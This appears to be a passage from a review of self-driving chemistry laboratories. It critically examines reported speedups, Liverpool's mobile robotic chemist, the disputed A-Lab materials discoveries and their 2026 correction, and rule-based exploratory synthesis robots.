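Adesiji and colleagues compare studies by their acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the learning algorithm needs. Only about 40% of the 111 studies they found on self-driving laboratories had tried to measure performance. Among those that reported an acceleration factor, the values ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

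The reported gain depends heavily on the reference method. Adesiji and colleagues summarize their finding as a sixfold average gain over random sampling, but their list of 33 factors also includes comparisons with grids, people and other algorithms. The median is 5 for the 19 comparisons with random search and about 35 for the six with a grid or a Latin hypercube. The problems also differ, so the reference method may not explain the whole gap, but a grid is easy to beat because it runs every planned experiment regardless of the results.

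Some individual factors also need careful interpretation. The highest, 100, comes from a simulation of Ada's palladium experiments, in which 100 chosen experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones. Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes light-emitting nanocrystals, has a factor of 37.5 (150 divided by 4) because it needed only four rounds of closed-loop experiments to beat the best of 150 spread-out ones. But its model had been trained on those same 150 experiments, so the laboratory could not have skipped them.

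A factor of about 5 over random search therefore seems a fair expectation, though even that may be too high. Most of the benchmarks replay old data, which limits the algorithm to experiments that someone has already run. Laboratories with disappointing results may also be less likely to publish a comparison. The counts usually leave out the experiments run to build the system and choose the ranges.

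Adesiji and colleagues also report that, after the same number of experiments, the learning algorithm's best result was between one and two times random search's in studies that compared the property being optimized. The advantage peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because random search eventually finds good conditions too. Ada stopped within this range, after making 35 films with two variables. Bayesian optimization mostly gets a laboratory to a good result sooner, which matters much more when each experiment takes a day than when a robot can run thousands.

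### What people still supply

*Automated self-optimization, intensification, and scale-up of photocatalysis in flow* states that people only defined the parameter space, prepared stock solutions and isolated the products. The first of these covers a good deal of work, and other laboratories needed further decisions:

| What people supply | Example |
|---|---|
| Variables | Ada varied dopant and heating time; people fixed the solvents, the spinning speed and the proportion of a third ingredient |
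| Ranges | Ada's dopant ratio stopped at 1, partly because the pseudomobility formula is not valid beyond it |
| Descriptors | The laser group replaced standard descriptions of molecules with ones learned from quantum-chemical calculations |
| Objective | BEAR stopped counting energy once the force fell below 50 N, so that crushing broken fragments would not count as toughness |
| Model settings | BEAR's group chose the kernel, the starting length scales and a starting noise level of 5 J |
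| Failure handling | Someone decides whether a failed run is repeated, left out or used as data |

The sequence of steps is usually fixed as well. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) notes that researchers often have to simplify real experiments to fit the standard method. It proposes an extension that uses measurements made partway through an experiment to decide what to do next.

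### Where the method fails

Bayesian optimization does poorly at the start of a campaign, when it has few results to learn from. In a study by Shields and co-workers, which Adesiji and colleagues summarize, 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimizer each tried to raise the yield of the same reaction by choosing from experiments with recorded results. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher, because they could use their knowledge of chemistry while the optimizer had only the results so far. By the fifteenth experiment the optimizer was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

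Adding variables makes the problem harder because each experiment covers a smaller fraction of the space. With BEAR's starting length scales, the region within one length scale of an experiment in every variable is 4% of the space with two variables, 0.16% with four and about 0.000002% with 11. Almost every candidate is then far from all the data and has the same prediction and uncertainty, so the acquisition function cannot distinguish them. Adesiji and colleagues find that the acceleration factor tends to grow with the number of variables, and call this a "blessing of dimensionality". The advantage is only relative to random search, which gets worse faster than Bayesian optimization as variables are added.

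Sharp peaks and noise also increase the number of experiments needed. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, that number grew in proportion to the steepness of the peak, and noise hurt performance most when the peak was sharp. Drift is harder to deal with. Under the standard model, the same settings give the same result in the first hour and the thirtieth, apart from random error. Chen and colleagues point out that reagents age and instruments drift, so old results can gradually become misleading.

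A badly chosen search space is the most serious failure because the results don't show whether anything better lies outside it, as in McMullen's two-variable benzaldehyde search. BEAR could find the toughest crossed barrel, but every barrel had two platforms and a ring of columns. The later study *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* moved to cylindrical shells with 11 adjustable parameters, which allow more than a trillion designs even with 13 settings for each. The new shape came from the researchers' hypothesis about how shells crumple, and BEAR could not have reached it by changing the four numbers that described a barrel.

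## The mobile robotic chemist of 2020

Ada, BEAR and RoboChem each had equipment arranged around one kind of experiment. Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool instead left the instruments at separate stations around an ordinary laboratory and programmed a robot to drive between them. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system ran 688 experiments in eight days, searching for a mixture that produces more hydrogen from water under light.

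Cooper told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a hardwired automated system can take a year, and that most chemistry instruments are designed for people. The group concluded that automating the researcher might make more sense than automating the instruments, although it would be technically difficult. Cooper recalled that the idea seemed crazy at the time. Kuka, which supplied the robot, didn't know whether it would work and asked why anyone would want to do it.

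The catalyst was a polymer powder called P10. When P10 absorbs light, it releases electrons that can turn water into hydrogen gas. Another ingredient, the scavenger, replaces those electrons and is consumed in the reaction. The benchmark scavenger, triethanolamine, comes from petrochemicals, and the group wanted one from a biological source. The robot first tested a fixed list of candidates and automatically retested any that gave more than 1 µmol of hydrogen. Most gave little or none. The amino acid L-cysteine was promising, though it gave less hydrogen than triethanolamine, and the group then tried to improve the mixture of P10 and cysteine.

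### From station to station

The robot is an arm with seven joints on a wheeled base and stands 1.75 metres tall. It navigates with laser scanners and a map of the room, which bring it to within 10 mm of its target. Placing a vial requires precision better than half a millimetre, so at each station the arm touches a black cube on the bench in six places, which locates the cube to within 0.12 mm.

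The robot handles vials in racks of 16. It loads them into a machine that weighs out the powder, then takes them to pumps that add the liquids while a balance tracks the weight. A capping machine flushes out the air with nitrogen and seals the vials, and an ultrasonic bath disperses the powder. The vials then go onto a vibrating rack above lamps. Finally, a gas chromatograph measures the hydrogen in the gas above the liquid.

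Light from the room could also drive the reaction, so the group at first ran the laboratory in the dark. This didn't affect the laser scanners, but it kept people out. Later the group turned the lights back on and painted the vials black.

The University of Liverpool's *Experiment too big?* reports that the robot made 319 trips, travelled 2.17 km and performed 6,500 manipulations during the campaign. The slowest step was chromatography, which took 232 minutes per batch, compared with 184 minutes for dispensing and illumination combined.

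### Choosing a batch

Each experiment tested a mixture of ten ingredients in a vial that held 5 mL of liquid. The amount of each ingredient could change only in fixed steps, which still left more than 98 million possible mixtures. To choose among them, the system used Bayesian optimization, adapted to propose a batch of experiments at a time.

Two vials in every batch were controls with only P10 and cysteine, used to check whether results were drifting. The total of 688 is exactly 43 batches of 16, so it apparently includes these controls, in which case the algorithm chose about 600 of the mixtures.

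A batch took about seven hours from the first powder to the last reading, but the laboratory finished one every four and a half hours on average because it prepared one batch while illuminating or analysing others. The algorithm must therefore have chosen many batches before the previous batch's results were complete, the same compromise as with BEAR's five printers.

According to Times Higher Education's *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* (2020), the system optimized the conditions within two to three days. This fits the group's simulations. The group fitted a model to the campaign's results and ran the search on it 100 times from random starting points. On average, the search took 161 experiments, or just under two days at the real laboratory's pace, to reach 95% of the highest hydrogen production. Because the model was based only on what the campaign had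 found, these simulations can't show how close the campaign came to the best possible mixture.

### What the search kept and dropped

| Ingredient | Type | Best mixture, per 5 mL |
|---|---|---|
| P10 | Catalyst | 5 mg |
| L-cysteine | Scavenger | 200 mg |
| Sodium hydroxide | Base | 6 mg |
| Sodium disilicate | Salt | 7.5 mg |
| Sodium chloride | Salt | None |
| SDS and PVP | Surfactants | None |
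| Methylene blue, rhodamine B and eosin Y | Dyes | None |

This mixture produced hydrogen 6.3 times as fast as the starting mixture. The gain did not come from using more catalyst, because the controls already contained 5 mg. When people tested the best mixture by hand outside the robot's equipment, under a lamp that imitates sunlight, it produced hydrogen 5.6 times as fast as a simple mixture of P10 and cysteine.

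The improvement over the benchmark scavenger, triethanolamine, is much smaller. In nine earlier batches, 5 mg of P10 with triethanolamine had produced an average of 17.8 µmol of hydrogen in an hour. The best mixture from the campaign works out at about 21 µmol, or 18% more. A separate timing test gave a lower rate for triethanolamine, about half that of the best mixture. The search made a biological scavenger competitive with a petrochemical one, which is useful but less dramatic than a sixfold gain. It used the same catalyst throughout, P10, which people had already made, and found better things to mix with it. The university's press release incorrectly states that the robot "discovered a new catalyst".

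*HypBO* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the same university, used 431 further experiments that the robot's developers had run under identical conditions. Some of these produced more hydrogen than any in the original campaign, so the campaign had not found the best mixture available. They also pointed to a region where sodium chloride helps, although the original search had left it out of its best mixture. With ten variables and 688 experiments, an ingredient may look useless only because it was tested in the wrong combinations.

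### Whose hypotheses?

Burger (2020) explains in *A mobile robotic researcher*, the doctoral thesis behind the project, that the ingredients came from five chemical hypotheses about which kinds of additive might help. For example, a dye might capture more light, and a surfactant might spread the powder more evenly through the water.

Burger describes the optimization as a way to evaluate these hypotheses, but the algorithm had no representation of them. It received ten amounts and one hydrogen reading per vial. The dyes reduced hydrogen production at every concentration, so people could conclude that adding them was a bad idea. Adam's software, by contrast, stored its hypotheses as logical statements and calculated which ones the results supported.

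The algorithm also could not use what the chemists already knew. They knew that the reaction needs some scavenger. They also had no obvious reason to use less than the maximum of 5 mg of the catalyst, P10, because the score was the total amount of hydrogen, with no penalty for using more catalyst. Cissé and colleagues point out that fixing P10 at 5 mg would have removed one of the ten variables.

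They tested how much this had cost by writing ten such pieces of prior knowledge as limits on the ingredients and giving them to a modified optimizer in a simulation. The search improved somewhat in its early stages and did better overall, but the gain was modest, partly because some of the knowledge was wrong. The chemists had expected small amounts of dye to help. An optimizer that knows no chemistry wastes experiments on questions a chemist could answer, but it also doesn't inherit the chemist's mistakes. (*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, a later project, had a language model propose mixtures for the same task.)

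### A general body with a narrow decision rule

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to act physically from the ability to adapt to results. The Liverpool system had both, but its physical abilities were far more general than its decision-making.

The robot could grip vials, racks and powder cartridges, and it could use equipment designed for people. For example, the chromatograph's sampling arm blocked access to the vial holders until someone pressed a button to park it, so the group programmed the robot to press the button. The chromatograph's software had no interface for other programs, so the group automated it with simulated mouse clicks and keystrokes.

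Some of the equipment was still custom-made. The group built the liquid dispensers and the lamp station itself, and had the capping machine made because no commercial instrument could do the job. The robot also needed a custom gripper and a calibration cube at its stations. A new task therefore still takes engineering, but much less than a new laboratory would. In *A mobile robotic process chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026), Cooper's group used a mobile robot of the same general kind, with a different gripper, to help make paracetamol in a one-litre reactor. The robot opens the door of a fume hood, adds powder, moves filter funnels and carries samples across the room.

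The optimizer could not use any of this flexibility. The stations had room for up to 20 powders and 14 liquids, but the optimizer could set the amounts of only ten ingredients. It could not add an eleventh, or send a vial with a surprising result to another instrument, although the arm could have carried it there. A separate program held the sequence of operations and sent the commands to the robot and the stations. Replacing the robot with a fixed line of machines would not have changed the optimizer's action space.

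### A thousand times faster

The Liverpool group estimated that the robot works 1,000 times faster than a person, and the figure went into headlines. BBC News' *Robotic scientists will 'speed up discovery'* extended it to scientific discovery as a whole. The calculation, in the supplement to the *Nature* article, is about something narrower. It compares the researcher's time needed for 1,000 experiments by three methods:

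| Method | Experiments per day | Researcher's time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 | 500 days | 700 days |
| The group's earlier, semi-automated robot | 100 | 5 days | 12 days |
| Mobile robot | 86 | Half a day | 12 days |

(The daily rate and total time for the mobile robot come from the pace of the eight-day campaign.)

The factor of 1,000 is 500 days divided by half a day, and it measures labour saved, not speed. Overall, the mobile robot is about 60 times as fast as a person who works five days a week, but no faster than the group's previous machine. Its advantage over that machine is that it works in batches of 16 instead of 100 and chooses the next batch without waiting for a person, so the algorithm can learn from the results much more often.

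Robots of this kind are slow. Brass and colleagues report that a person can make a batch of paracetamol in about three hours, while their robotic system takes about seven, partly because the robot moves slowly for safety. A robot produces more by working at night and at weekends. They project 12 times a chemist's weekly output, but only if one robot serves five reactors around the clock, which they acknowledge the present system cannot do.

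The half day of set-up also excludes the work of building the system. Times Higher Education says development took two years, while the University of Liverpool's *Nature article features robot chemist* reports that Benjamin Burger spent three years building and programming the robot. At two experiments a day, a person could have run all 688 in 344 working days. If the robot had done nothing else, building it would have taken more labour than it saved. But it processed 5,201 samples between April and July 2019 alone, which would have taken one person more than ten years by hand, so building such a robot looks worthwhile for a laboratory with enough similar experiments to run.

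People also had to look after the equipment. Eight cameras watched the stations, and the system sent a text message when vials or chemicals ran low. By July 2019 there was one error per 200 samples, which would mean three or four errors in a campaign of this size. An operator could often clear an error remotely after checking on camera that it was safe to continue. The press release's phrase "no additional guidance" is fair for the choice of experiments, but the equipment needed more attention than the phrase suggests.

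Another weakness of the comparison is that nobody would do the work by hand in this way. The group thought a researcher would probably have given up, since finding even a modest improvement might have taken 50 experiments, or 25 days. A chemist with time for 50 experiments would choose them differently, perhaps starting with the full 5 mg of catalyst. The group did not run a fair test of speed, which would measure how long the robot and a chemist each take to reach an equally good mixture.

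### What chemists made of it

Derek Lowe (2020), in *Robo-Chemist*, called the work at heart "a pretty straightforward implementation of modern reaction optimization", with a mobile robot added. That is accurate, since the novel and difficult part was getting a robot to handle thousands of vials in sequence. Cooper recalled thinking, a year into the project, that the team would never manage it, and it took another year to get from several failures a day to runs of several days.

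Nessa Carson, an industrial chemist who works on automation, told Chemistry World that the five starting hypotheses were like the intelligent guesses that begin any screening project. But Carson thought people would not have found these improvements in a single set of experiments, because having to run 688 experiments would have deterred even the most diligent chemist. Lee Cronin of the University of Glasgow was enthusiastic about a mobile robot with "cognitive abilities", but that phrase overstates what the optimizer does, which is adjust ten amounts. Cronin made a better practical point, that other laboratories need a cheaper system and a workflow they can copy. The robot cost £100,000, according to BBC News.

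Cooper acknowledged that some failures will always happen and that future robots would have to adapt to them. Photocatalysis results were also easy for a machine to interpret, because they consist of one or two numbers, the amounts of hydrogen and oxygen. Interpreting an NMR spectrum is much harder, and the group took that on later with a pair of mobile robots. Cooper thought such systems might eventually draw on the scientific literature to consider new approaches. But he said the technology did not yet help researchers with their hardest question, which is what to work on.

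## The A-Lab and its disputed discoveries

The Liverpool robot's optimizer received one number per vial, the amount of hydrogen. Results from the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory are much harder to interpret, because each experiment ends with an X-ray pattern from which software has to work out which materials the sample contains. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists objected that the patterns did not support this and that none of the compounds was new. A correction in January 2026 lowered the count to 36, stopped presenting the compounds as new to science, and replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the title.

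### Targets and first recipes

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals with energies calculated from quantum mechanics. Many of its entries are predictions that nobody has tested. A compound counts as stable if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy. Szymanski and colleagues kept compounds that were stable or within 10 milli-electronvolts (meV) per atom of stability, and compared them with a similar database from Google DeepMind. They ruled out radioactive, very rare and some toxic elements, and any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or a collection of published syntheses. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were expected to survive in air at furnace temperatures. From these, they chose the compounds whose starting powders, called precursors, were easy to get.

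Software then proposed up to five recipes per target, based on 33,343 procedures extracted from the literature. Szymanski and colleagues work through one example, the magnesium nickel phosphate MgNi(PO₃)₄, in their supplementary notes. The first recipe combined the most common precursors: magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. For the second, a model searched for the most similar known compound made from different precursors. It found a barium magnesium phosphate, and the software replaced the barium carbonate in that recipe with nickel oxide. Another model predicted a temperature for each recipe, and the system used the average, 900 °C, so that one furnace could heat them all. These models had learned from text but could only fill in precursors and a temperature, so they were not general planners.

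Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours in batches of up to eight samples, ground the products and scanned each one with X-rays for eight minutes. People refilled the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with faults.

### Reading a diffraction pattern

A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. A scan therefore shows a series of peaks that helps identify the material. A powder that contains three materials gives three overlapping sets of peaks.

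The A-Lab's software analyzed these patterns in two steps. First, a neural network predicted which materials were present. The group trained a separate version for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements. They had to simulate the target's pattern from its calculated structure. Such calculations overestimate a crystal's volume by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks, so another model corrected the volume before the pattern was simulated.

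The second step was Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The usual measure of the mismatch is

*R*wp = √[Σ *wᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢyᵢ*²],

where *yᵢ* is the measured intensity at angle *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the calculated intensity, and *wᵢ* gives more weight to more precise readings. A program chose which features of the model to adjust, and its training rewarded it for lowering *R*wp. That training used eight patterns, all from one compound, Li₂MnO₃. The group then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This is a very small basis for reading the products of hundreds of reactions among dozens of elements.

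### When a recipe failed

If the target made up half of the product or less, an active-learning program called ARROWS³ proposed further experiments. It assumes that powders react two at a time and that steps releasing little energy will be slow.

The group describes how this worked for the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. Four recipes at 1,100 °C gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C, all four produced the same two intermediates, and turning these into the target would release only 8 meV per atom. The program therefore proposed two new sets of precursors. One followed the same route as before, but the other formed a different intermediate, from which the final step releases 77 meV per atom. Heating that set to 1,000 °C gave a product that was 75% target.

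The program also recorded which pairs of materials reacted, so it could skip experiments with predictable results. For the target CaTiNiP₂O₉, 18 sets of precursors and four temperatures gave 72 possible experiments. The program could drop 24 of them immediately, because earlier runs had shown that calcium hydroxide turns into calcium oxide, which was already among the precursors.

Active learning contributed fairly little to the 41 successes first reported. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of them, and ARROWS³, the active-learning program, produced only six. The program also had a narrow range of actions to choose from. Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 failed targets. A chemist would try regrinding the powder or heating it for longer, but the program could do neither. People reground or reheated the samples by hand and obtained two more targets. For BaGdCrFeO₆, the program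 tried five sets of precursors before running out of distinct routes. The group later suspected that the calculated energies were wrong, which the program had no way to account for.

### The objections

The original article reported a 71% success rate and stated that, to the group's knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets. According to Chemistry World, the materials chemist Robert Palgrave raised objections soon after publication. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes a letter to *Nature* in which Palgrave argued that some fitted models differed drastically from the measured patterns.

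The full critique came from Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. It covers 43 compounds, the 41 from the campaign and the two finished by hand. The A-Lab group had classed 36 of these as full successes and seven as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half of the sample. (These 36 are not the 36 in the later correction.) Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of the 36 full successes:

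| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| The predicted structure is ordered, but nothing shows order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common error concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. In a crystal that contains magnesium and nickel, each metal may have its own positions in a regular pattern (ordered), or the two may share positions at random (disordered). The Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, so it can list the ordered version of a material as untested even when chemists have long known the disordered form.

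Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds finished by hand, is a clear case. The predicted ordered structure should give an extra peak near 21°, and the measured pattern has none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the repeating unit of the crystal shrinks steadily from 4.214 Å (ångströms) for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 Å, so the share of nickel among the metal atoms was about

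(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

close to the quarter that the recipe called for. The powder had the intended composition, but it was an ordinary disordered mixture of a kind that chemists had studied for years.

Some of the A-Lab's scans could not have shown whether a compound was ordered or disordered. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would distinguish the two versions lies at 9.3°, but the scans started at 10°. Five of the reported compounds are closely related to Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment. For the one containing tin, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns.

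The poor fits also make the reported yields unreliable. When Leeman and colleagues refitted the pattern for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, they could explain it with two leftover starting materials and two known compounds. Only one of these had the target's composition, and it made up 21% of the sample, well short of the 50% the loop required.

The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published graphs, with some loss of quality, and did not refit all 43 patterns. They describe their fits as better than the originals but not definitive. But for many compounds they only had to show that known materials explained the pattern about as well, since a claim of discovery has to rule those materials out. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered nothing new, because it had probably made only three compounds as predicted and other researchers had already reported all three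 between 2021 and 2023.

### The reply and the correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the Berkeley group conceded in its first reply that the A-Lab did not meet human standards, but maintained that it offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". The group also said that the materials were new to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues countered that the data did not prove that the predicted materials could be made, and that a paper about "novel materials" implies more than novelty to one laboratory.

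The formal correction came more than two years after publication. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the original statement that 52 targets had no earlier synthesis reports, which concerned the scientific literature. The corrected article acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

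The group also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers for *Nature* assessed the work. The counts changed in two steps:

| | Targets | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 58 | 41 | – | 17 |
| Without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which was in the training data by mistake | 57 | 40 | – | 17 |
| After the manual reanalysis | 57 | 36 | 4 | 17 |

The success rate is now 63%. For the four inconclusive compounds, diffraction alone cannot separate the target from other known materials. (The copy of the corrected article on PubMed Central still has the old summary line, with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.)

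The correction upholds 36 compounds and the critique accepts three, mainly because they define success differently. The corrected article counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, at any purity. By that standard Mg₃NiO₄ is a success, and the article still lists it as one of the two extra compounds made by hand. Leeman and colleagues regard ordered and disordered versions as different materials, because order can change magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

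The corrected standard is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a compound of a given composition and general structure, and the A-Lab seems fairly good at that. The standard is wrong for discovery because it counts materials that chemists already had. The evidence does not establish that any of the 36 was new to science.

### Why the loop could not catch the errors

The robots weighed, heated and scanned permitted powders within the limits people had set, and none of the objections concerns this work. The laboratory could operate safely and still report wrong results because one fixed module determined what each sample contained and no other part of the loop checked its output.

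The stopping rule made this worse because a campaign ended once the software reported a success, even a false one. A wrongly reported failure led to more experiments, which might expose the mistake. Wrong identifications could also enter the record of reactions that the program used for other targets. Szymanski and colleagues reply that the software was generally reliable at identifying the main material in each sample, which guided the search, but less reliable with mixtures.

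Measuring the products' composition might have helped. More diffraction patterns would have added little, just as more growth curves would not have corrected Adam's mistake about the regulator gene. When the syntheses of CaCr₂P₂O₉ kept failing, researchers measured the elements in one product and found a phosphorus-to-metal ratio of 0.37 instead of the expected 0.66, which showed that part of the phosphate had evaporated. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring composition for every claimed new material, but the A-Lab's loop had only diffraction.

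People share the responsibility. When an automated fit was poor, they analysed the pattern themselves, and in some cases they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one. They also claimed that the compounds were new. The software only identified materials from a list and could not check whether they were new to science.

### What the A-Lab has done since

The group has since written a new program for reading the patterns. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that builds combinations of up to five materials, adding another only if it clearly improves the fit. The program reports every combination that fits about equally well. For a supposed new compound, it can also test whether the sample is instead a mixture of known ones. People then choose between the candidates, or further measurements distinguish them.

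On 20 patterns from A-Lab reactions, Dara's best answer accounted for every peak in 15, compared with 16 for a human expert and 7 for a widely used commercial program. The expert had access to Dara's suggestions, so the expert's result is not independent of Dara's. Accounting for every peak doesn't prove that the materials were identified correctly, as the dispute had shown.

In July 2026 the group released a dataset of 1,035 reactions, one for every pair of 46 common precursors. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as the work of a self-driving laboratory, but the robots worked through a complete list, so this was not a closed loop. The more important change is in how the group judged the results. Researchers checked the software's interpretations and redid the ones they thought wrong. Two experts then independently scored the fit for each scan,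 and a third settled disagreements. The dataset also includes failed reactions, which published recipes usually leave out.

The group used the data to test Tammann's rule, a rule of thumb that two powders start to react at about two-thirds of the lower melting point. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) reports that only 25% of the 1,000 pairs with usable products had reacted at roughly that temperature. The test was somewhat strict, because the system rounded temperatures down to the nearest 100 °C and heated each sample for only an hour. For example, lithium carbonate melts at 720 °C, so the rule gives 480 °C, but the furnace ran at 400 °C.

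The group also built a model to replace Tammann's rule. Each experiment shows only whether a reaction starts above or below one temperature, but combining many such results gives an estimate of its starting temperature. On 26 reactions with measured starting temperatures, a model with three inputs was off by 88 °C on average, compared with 131 °C for the rule. Adding 29 more inputs, devised with help from a language model, did not improve it.

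## Exploratory synthesis by mobile robots following fixed rules

The A-Lab's software always had a target compound. In exploratory synthesis, chemists often combine building blocks to see what forms, so there may be no target and no yield to improve. Andrew Cooper's group at Liverpool, which had built the mobile robotic chemist of 2020, automated some of this work with hand-written rules instead of an optimizer. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan et al., 2024) describes two mobile robots that carried samples from a synthesis machine to two instruments. A program then marked each reaction as a pass or a fail and continued only with the passes.

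### Why exploration resists optimization

An optimizer can use yield as its objective only if chemists know which product they want, because they can't measure the yield of a product they haven't identified. This is a problem in supramolecular chemistry, where small molecules and metal ions assemble themselves into larger structures, and the same ingredients can form a hollow cage, a helix, a long polymer or a mixture.

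Chemists usually identify a product with at least two instruments. A mass spectrometer measures an ion's mass-to-charge ratio (*m*/*z*). The ratio indicates which atoms a molecule contains, but not how they are arranged. The peaks in an NMR spectrum depend on the surroundings of the hydrogen atoms, so they reveal more about structure, but they overlap in a mixture. Some products give a complicated NMR spectrum and a simple mass spectrum, others give the reverse, and some give no mass signal at all, so no fixed weighting of the two measurements would suit every product.

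A correctly identified product may still not be worth pursuing. The Engineer's *AI-driven mobile robots cooperate to conduct chemical synthesis* points out that this can depend on the product's novelty or on how costly and complex it is to make. In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees argued that discovery is just "optimization of novelty in a large parameter space". The group replied that this would require a novelty score that software could calculate from the NMR and mass spectra, and that it was unclear how to get one. The reply is convincing, because a program that rewarded spectra unlike any on record might give a contaminated sample a very high score.

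### Two robots and their instruments

The synthesis machine, a commercial Chemspeed ISynth, dispensed liquids, heated and shook the vials, and prepared a separate sample for each instrument. One robot took samples to a liquid chromatograph with an attached mass spectrometer, and the other took samples to a benchtop NMR spectrometer. The group motorized the synthesizer's door but left the instruments unmodified, so people could use them between measurements.

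Two referees questioned the need for a second robot. According to the article's *Supplementary Information*, the robots were active only about 10% of the time. In response to the referees, the group designed a gripper and sample racks that let a single robot do everything. A robot cost about £130,000, compared with £1.4 million for the synthesis and analysis equipment.

### How the rules work

Before each run, chemists chose the starting materials and set a test for each kind of spectrum. The three applications used different tests:

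| | Ureas and thioureas | Metal-ion assemblies | Light-driven reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMR test | The spectrum differs enough from that of the starting materials | About as many peaks as the starting materials, in different positions | None |
| Mass test | The expected product is among the main components | At least two ions match a possible assembly | The expected product is present |
| To continue | Pass both | Pass both | Single stage |
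| Next step | Repeat at three times the volume, then two further reactions | Repeat six times, then test for binding | None |

The software marked each reaction in a spreadsheet column, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The synthesizer multiplied the volumes for the next stage by this number, so it dispensed nothing for a failed reaction. The software could therefore remove branches from a plan that people had written, but it could not add a reagent, change a temperature or retry a failed reaction under other conditions.

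### One urea from start to finish

The first application imitated a common routine in drug research: making several related molecules, then building on the ones that worked. Three amines each reacted separately with an isocyanate and an isothiocyanate to give three ureas and three thioureas.

The NMR test checked whether anything had reacted. The software added the spectra of the two starting materials together and compared the sum with the spectrum of the mixture by dynamic time warping, a method that stretches curves locally to line them up. In its basic form, the distance between curves *a* and *b* is the smallest possible value of

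Σ |*aᵢ* − *bⱼ*|,

over all ways of pairing their points in order without leaving any out. The curves (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0, 0) differ by 10 if compared point by point, but their warped distance is zero, because the second is the first with its peak slightly shifted. Adding a new peak of height 3, to make (0, 5, 0, 3, 0), raises the distance to 3. The method therefore tolerates small shifts but registers new peaks.

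The group's records make it possible to follow one of the ureas, compound 6, through every stage:

| Stage | NMR | Mass spectrum (*m*/*z*) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction, 2 mL of each solution | Distance of 36.6 from the starting materials | 311.06 expected, 310.93 found | Pass |
| Repeat with 6 mL of each | Matches the first reaction | 311.06 expected, 311.12 found | Pass |
| Reaction with zidovudine, an HIV drug | Recorded but not tested | 578.16 expected, 578.07 found | Pass |
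| Reaction with 2-bromopyridine | Recorded but not tested | 388.09 expected, 388.00 found | Pass |

By contrast, thiourea 11 had an NMR distance of only 23.6 and no matching mass, so it failed both tests and the synthesizer made no more of it. The lowest distance that passed was 35.8, for another thiourea.

The last pass in the table was a mistake. The product had reacted with itself to form an extra ring, which rearranged its atoms but left its mass unchanged. Chemists discovered this from the NMR data after purification and confirmed it by X-ray diffraction of a crystal.

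The chemists had dropped the NMR test for these final reactions because the benchtop instrument could not separate the peaks of such complex molecules well enough. Dai and colleagues cite the error as an argument for combining different measurements. But the earlier NMR test only checked whether the spectrum had changed, so it would probably have passed the ring compound too, and catching the error would have required a test for the structure.

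Five of the six ureas and thioureas passed, and all five gave matching results at the larger volume. Of the ten further reactions, seven passed, including the one that formed the wrong product. The run took almost four days, and people restocked chemicals between stages. Dai and colleagues judged afterwards that a medicinal chemist would have made essentially the same decisions.

### Cages, helices and their guests

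In the second, more exploratory application, the group looked for hosts, which are hollow assemblies that can hold a smaller guest molecule. They combined three carbonyl compounds with three amines and two metal ions, zinc and copper, to give 18 mixtures.

The NMR test relied on symmetry. In a symmetric assembly, every copy of a building block has the same surroundings and gives the same peaks. A cage of four zinc ions, four amines and 12 aldehydes therefore gives about as many peaks as one amine and one aldehyde, but in different positions. Polymers and messy mixtures usually give many more peaks.

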